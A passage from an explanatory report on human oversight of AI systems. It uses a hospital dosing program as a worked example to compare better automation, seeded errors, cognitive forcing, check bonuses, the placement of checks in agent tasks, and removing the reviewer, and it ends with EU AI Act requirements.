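The new version may also lead staff to use the program for different prescriptions. Suppose the old version handled only adults, and 5 wrong doses in every 10,000 reached them. Pharmacists worked out newborns' doses by hand, and 40 in every 10,000 were wrong. The hospital then uses the new version for both groups, and the rates fall to 3 for adults and 30 for newborns. If one prescription in ten is for a newborn, the rate for everything the program handles rises from 5 to 5.7 per 10,000, although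 both groups are safer.

The hospital should therefore compare adults with adults and newborns with newborns, and calculate an overall rate that includes the prescriptions staff fill without the program. In this example, that rate falls from 8.5 to 5.7 wrong doses per 10,000.

#### Slow loss of skill

A three-month comparison can't detect a loss of skill that takes years. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do their task without AI to maintain their skill. A hospital could also use those sessions as a test, giving pharmacists a set of prescriptions to work out by hand before the upgrade and every six months after it. It would then compare their results with those from pharmacies still using the old version.

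Eventually every pharmacy will want the new version. If the group releases it in random order over a year, the first pharmacies will have used it for a year longer than the last, and worse unaided results in those first pharmacies would suggest that skill is fading. This comparison would miss a loss that happens entirely in the first few months of use, because all the pharmacies would have suffered it by the time of the comparison.

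### Interpreting the results

The table lists patterns the hospital might see after an upgrade, assuming it has compared similar prescriptions and used seeded errors of similar difficulty. If escaped errors rise while checking time falls, the hospital can use the break-even cost to judge whether the time saved is worth the extra errors.

| Observed pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Overrides fall, the seeded miss rate stays level and audits find fewer errors | The program has improved and pharmacists are as careful as before |
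| The seeded miss rate rises, but audits still find fewer errors | Less careful checking has cancelled part of the improvement |
| The seeded miss rate rises and audits find as many errors or more | Less careful checking has cancelled the improvement or caused a reversal |
| The seeded miss rate stays level, but audits find more errors | The new version's errors are harder to spot than the seeded ones, or it makes more errors in real use than in testing |
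| The seeded miss rate falls, but audits find as many errors as before | Pharmacists may have learned to recognise the fakes |
| Checking time falls, but the seeded miss rate stays level | The checks that pharmacists dropped caught little, or the fakes are too easy |
| Unaided test results fall only in pharmacies with the new version | Pharmacists are losing skill, even if they still catch most errors |

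## Choosing between better automation, better oversight and no overseer

Suppose the hospital's measurements show that more wrong doses have reached patients since its upgrade. The original program got 1 per cent of doses wrong, and five wrong doses in every 10,000 prescriptions reached patients. The new one gets only 0.1 per cent wrong, but six reach patients because the pharmacist now misses 60 per cent of the errors. The hospital could buy a still better program, help the pharmacist check doses, go back to the old program or stop checking altogether. The best choice depends largely on how much harm a wrong dose does.

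### Improving reliability further

A further upgrade helps if it makes the program reliable enough to pass the range in which harm rises. By the bound given earlier, a version that gets at most 0.05 per cent of doses wrong is safe to install however the pharmacist responds, as long as staff use the program for the same prescriptions and its errors are no more harmful.

To confirm that rate with 95 per cent confidence, the hospital would have to test the system on about 6,000 of its own past prescriptions and find no errors. An expert who spent two minutes judging each output would need 200 hours.

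The option fails if no available version is good enough. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that AI that generates its output probabilistically cannot reach a zero error rate in fields where errors have very serious consequences. It also cites a result suggesting that such systems must be able to decline to answer to avoid errors. A program that refers doubtful prescriptions to the pharmacist may therefore be a better purchase than a slightly more accurate one that answers everything.

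### Making checking cheaper

Lijo's model shows how faster checking differs from better automation. The table starts with an AI that gets 10 per cent of drafts wrong and an analyst who needs five minutes on average to find an error. Total cost again includes checking, repairs and the losses from undetected errors.

| Change | Checking time per draft | Drafts that go out wrong | Total cost per draft |
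|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 18.3 min |
| AI fails a tenth as often | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 5.9 min |
| Analyst finds errors twice as fast | 7.9 min | 0.42% | 11.4 min |
| Both | 2.1 min | 0.42% | 4.7 min |

The better AI saves more time, but only faster checking reduces the number of errors that reach the client. Once the AI is good, faster checking also leads the analyst to check for longer (2.1 minutes instead of 0.8), because they find more errors per minute. A manager who judged a new checking tool only by time spent would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

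Experiments support the basic idea. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations of an AI's advice reduced overreliance only when verifying the advice took less effort than doing the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that people also engaged more when the consequences of an error were more obvious. It argues against telling reviewers to be more careful, because this treats attention as a personality trait. In the pharmacy, the program could show the patient's weight, kidney function and usual dose range beside each proposed dose, so the pharmacist doesn't have to look them up.

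Some tasks have no easy check. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which discusses university mathematics, argues that verifying a research-level argument or an unfamiliar model takes as much competence as producing one. A student who can recite the formal definition of a limit but can't use it may also miss a mistake in an AI's proof. People often most want help with tasks that are this hard to check. If an organisation can't make such tasks easier to check, it has to employ overseers who could do the work themselves.

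### Telling overseers where the system fails

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system as one potential remedy for automation bias. Publishing the system's overall failure rate takes little effort and can correct overtrust. But an overseer who had been too suspicious may check less once she learns how good the system is, and even a well-informed overseer may sensibly let some errors through.

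Telling the analyst where the AI's failures cluster can achieve much more. Suppose the AI in Lijo's example gets 3 per cent of drafts wrong. If she treats all drafts alike, she spends 6.3 minutes checking each one, and 0.85 per cent go out wrong. Suppose she then learns that all the errors are in one tenth of the drafts, which she can recognise in advance. The failure rate in that tenth is 30 per cent, so she checks each of those drafts for 17.8 minutes and skips the rest. Her average checking time falls to 1.8 minutes per draft, and only 0.085 per cent of all drafts go out wrong.

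The danger is that some errors will fall outside the drafts she checks. If one in ten did, nearly 0.4 per cent of drafts would go out with errors, which is still less than half the original figure. A larger shift could wipe out the gain, and a software update can move the errors without changing the overall error rate. The hospital should therefore test each new version separately on every group of patients and keep auditing a few of the prescriptions that pharmacists no longer check.

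### Sustaining vigilance

Seeded failures can keep an overseer alert without exposing anybody to more of the system's real errors. If the hospital seeds wrong doses into 1 per cent of prescriptions, the pharmacist sees about as many as she did with the original program. If this restored her old miss rate of 5 per cent, one wrong dose in 20,000 prescriptions would reach a patient.

That is the most hopeful case. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, inserted targets mainly helped people find similar targets, so the hospital would need to seed many kinds of error. Seeding also takes the pharmacist's time, and some errors are too dangerous to seed.

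Variable reliability also kept people alert in the 1992 flight simulation. To copy this directly, the hospital would have to make its program worse some of the time. It could instead vary the number of seeded errors from week to week, but it is unknown whether this would have the same effect.

Practice without the system addresses fading skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, along with rotating overseers and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. The main drawback is the working time required. Pharmacists can practise on past prescriptions, so that their mistakes don't reach patients. The evidence from airline pilots is only indirect. Practice will also do little for a pharmacist who knows the right dose but doesn't look at the one on the screen.

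#### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing functions* are designs that make people think before they accept a system's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of them with an AI that suggested how to cut the carbohydrates in a meal and was wrong on a quarter of the meals. One design made people decide before seeing the advice, another made them click to see it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people.

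| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people who used them still did much worse than people without AI on the meals the AI got wrong. Across all meals, they did no better than people who saw the advice immediately. Judging by the averages, they were right about 67 per cent of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72 per cent for the immediate-advice group. That gap may be due to chance. If it is real, the designs become less useful as the AI improves. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong 10 per cent of the time, forcing would lower their overall accuracy from about 66 to 63 per cent.

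Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. They answered questions about the plan's assumptions, questions about what would happen if a step changed, both kinds or neither. Overreliance was lower with the questions about assumptions than with the what-if questions, but no version differed significantly from no questions.

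Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, but the group that got them over-relied the most. An organisation therefore shouldn't choose a design by asking users which they like. *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, urges caution about claims that such a small nudge has a big effect.

Cognitive forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 10,000 prescriptions would add 83 hours. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM, Buçinca's participants disliked it, although professionals in high-stakes fields may be more willing to accept it. The pharmacy could reserve cognitive forcing for drugs such as morphine.

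### Paying for checks

An employer who pays for correct results has to offer ever larger bonuses as the AI improves, because checking so rarely affects the outcome. Yin and colleagues propose paying for seeded failures instead. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a random share s of tasks and pays a bonus b whenever the worker corrects one. If checking costs her effort worth e and catches a share d of errors, she will check when

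b ≥ e/(s × d)

This condition does not depend on the AI's own failure rate. In the earlier example, checking takes ten cents' worth of effort and catches 90 per cent of errors. If the employer seeds errors in 1 per cent of tasks, the bonus has to be $11.11, but he pays it on only 0.9 per cent of tasks, an average of ten cents per task. With an AI that fails 1 per cent of the time, paying for correct results instead would cost him about $11.10 per task.

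At a failure rate of 1 per cent, he should now keep the checks, because checking and the errors that still escape cost him 15 cents per task, compared with 50 cents if nobody checks. He should drop the checks only if the failure rate falls below about 0.22 per cent. These figures leave out the cost of making the seeded tasks, which could be large if each needs an expert.

Yin and colleagues proved that their mechanism sustains effort at a finite cost, but they tested it only with simulated workers. In simulations of labelling survey and protein data, the mechanism, combined with a method for choosing which items to label, reached the same statistical precision for 70 to 80 per cent less money. Real workers might learn to recognise the seeded tasks, or might not realise that checking pays.

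*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) tested a different bonus on 180 people. Each had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted images, and could either accept an AI's label or choose their own without the AI's on the screen. One group earned 6 pence for each correct label. The second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen the label themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had chosen the label themselves and the AI was unsure about the image.

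| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose a label themselves, but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct labels | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced the share of labels that people accepted outright, but accuracy hardly changed. Several people admitted that they had only pretended to choose a label and had copied the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Others may simply have agreed with the AI.

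Holstein and colleagues report the targeted bonus's gain of 1 percentage point as highly significant. But the gain was only 0.09 of a standard deviation, which would normally be far from significant with 60 people in each group. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying the averages gives about 15 correct labels each, compared with 16 for people without a bonus. The results are good evidence that money changes how people use advice, and a reason not to pay them merely to disagree with a machine or to look busy.

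Professionals may need less encouragement to check automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four tested experts on tasks suited to their work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The survey suggests that much of the measured bias came from participants who had no reason to review the advice properly. Thirteen studies of different tasks can't establish this, but they give an employer reason to measure the miss rate before paying to reduce it.

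### Placing checks within a long task

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task such as booking a trip. One early mistake can spoil every later step if the user checks only at the end, but checking every step saves her little work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places checks where they minimise the expected time to finish the task correctly. They tested it with 48 people who monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Intermediate checks cut completion time by about 14 per cent compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

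A simpler calculation shows how the best spacing changes when the agent improves. Let each check take a minutes, each step take t minutes, and the agent go wrong on a share p of steps. With a check every n steps, a mistake spoils about half of those steps on average, so the expected time lost per step is

a/n + p × t × n/2

This is smallest when n = √(2a/(p × t)). If a check takes one minute, a step takes half a minute and the agent errs on 3 per cent of steps, the user should check about every 12 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.3 per cent, she should check about every 37 steps, so she only needs to check a 30-step task at the end.

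This assumes that each check finds the mistake and that the agent can redo the work. If a step can't be undone, such as sending a payment, the check has to come before it, however reliable the agent is. The testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of approval requests grew, so a few checks before the steps that could do serious damage will probably protect the user better than a request at every step.

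### Deploying a deliberately weaker system

Dell'Acqua argued that an organisation may get better decisions from a less accurate AI, because people who expect mistakes keep making an effort. The organisation is better off with the less accurate AI if people's effort falls faster than accuracy rises.

Choosing the weaker AI, however, discards accuracy the organisation already has. In his experiment, recruiters given the weaker AI did slightly better, but that may well have been chance, and the better AI alone would have beaten both groups by about 10 percentage points.

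The pharmacy has a better argument for going back to its old program, since the upgrade increased harm. But a weaker program helps only because the pharmacist sees more errors, and seeding can show her as many without adding real ones that she might miss. Even if she still missed 20 per cent of the new program's errors, only two wrong doses in 10,000 would get through.

A weaker system makes most sense where seeding is impossible and no available version is good enough to work alone. Even then, Koopman's point about traffic lights suggests that reducing what the system does may be better than making it fail more often.

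### Removing the overseer

An overseer reduces errors only if she corrects more wrong outputs than she spoils right ones. With h again as the rate at which she errs when the system is right, this requires

q × (1 − m) > (1 − q) × h

In the pharmacy, the new program gets ten doses wrong in 10,000 and the pharmacist corrects four of them. If she also changes more than four correct doses to wrong ones, patients would be safer without her checks. As the program improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more correct doses that she might change by mistake, so checks that once helped patients can start to harm them. Even if her checks still do slightly more good than harm, she might prevent more harm by doing other work.

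An average can hide the cases where she matters most. Suppose the program is nearly perfect for adults but gets 2 per cent of newborns' doses wrong. She might add nothing for adults but prevent most of the harm to newborns. The hospital should decide separately for each kind of prescription. It should also be wary of removing checks on unusual cases, because it has too few on record to know how often the program gets them wrong.

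Removing the overseer also raises the question of who answers for a wrong dose. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that accountability rests with a person. If the hospital delegates the checking to a second AI, somebody has to verify that AI's work, and the chain of checks eventually ends with a human reviewer who has limited time. But keeping a pharmacist doesn't settle the question either. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A pharmacist who has four seconds per prescription is responsible for catching errors without having enough time to check for them.

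Gaube and colleagues also distinguish between correcting individual outputs as they appear and monitoring a system's performance over time. A hospital that stops checking every dose can still audit a sample, track errors by type of patient and withdraw the program if its performance gets worse. A named manager could be accountable for that work, and would probably have more power to prevent the next wrong dose than a pharmacist who approves doses one at a time.

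#### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act limits this choice because Article 14 requires people to oversee AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, intervene, and override, reverse or disregard what the system produces. This list does not include a general duty to approve every output, so a hospital might comply by checking selected doses and monitoring the rest, but it would need legal advice. Mitchell and colleagues add that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what is expected of them.

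These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. A dosing program could well fall into the second group.

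### A decision procedure

An organisation can combine all this in five steps.

1. Measure the failure rate, the miss rate and the rate of needless corrections on its own tasks, separately for each kind of task.
2. If a better version is available, compare its failure rate with the current rate of escaped failures. If it is lower and use stays the same, the main question is the price.
3. Estimate the cost of an escaped failure, including the harm to people outside the organisation.
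4. For each option the law allows, add the cost of checking, the cost of the system and the expected harm. Choose the lowest total.
5. Release the choice in stages and measure again, because overseers may not respond as expected.

The next table applies the fourth step to the pharmacy, with invented figures for 10,000 prescriptions. It expresses the harm from a wrong dose in hours of pharmacists' time, so that the hospital can add it to the time spent checking. The targeted checks cover the tenth of prescriptions that contain eight of the program's ten errors. The pharmacist spends a minute on each of these prescriptions and misses a quarter of the errors in them. With seeding, she spends 30 seconds on every prescription and about seven hours dealing with seeded errors, and misses one real error in ten. The table ignores correct doses that she changes to wrong ones.

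| Option | Checking time | Wrong doses reaching patients | Total if each costs 1 hour | Total if each costs 10 hours | Total if each costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old program, careful checks | 83 h | 5 | 88 h | 133 h | 583 h |
| New program, present checks | 33 h | 6 | 39 h | 93 h | 633 h |
| New program, no checks | 0 h | 10 | 10 h | 100 h | 1,000 h |
| New program, targeted checks | 17 h | 4 | 21 h | 57 h | 417 h |
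| New program, full checks with seeding | 90 h | 1 | 91 h | 100 h | 190 h |

If a wrong dose does less harm than the loss of about 2.8 hours, the hospital should stop checking. If the harm is equal to losing between 2.8 and about 24 hours, targeted checks are best. Above that, the pharmacist should check everything, with seeded errors to keep her alert. Targeted checks take less time and let fewer wrong doses through than either the present arrangement or going back to the old program, so neither of those is ever the best choice.

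The answer changes again if the hospital can buy the version that gets only 0.01 per cent of doses wrong. Suppose it costs as much as 40 hours of pharmacists' time for every 10,000 prescriptions. Without any checks, it lets through one wrong dose, the same number as full checking with seeding, for less than half the cost. It becomes the best choice once a wrong dose costs more than about eight hours of pharmacists' time. Adding full checks would be worthwhile only if a wrong dose cost more than 100 hours, assuming that the pharmacist still missed one error in ten.

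The hospital can make different choices for different drugs. A wrong dose of a vitamin may do so little harm that nobody needs to check vitamin doses, but a wrong dose of morphine can kill, and preventing a death is worth far more than 100 hours of anyone's time. The hospital could let the program handle vitamins without human checks and use the time this saves to check every dose of morphine.
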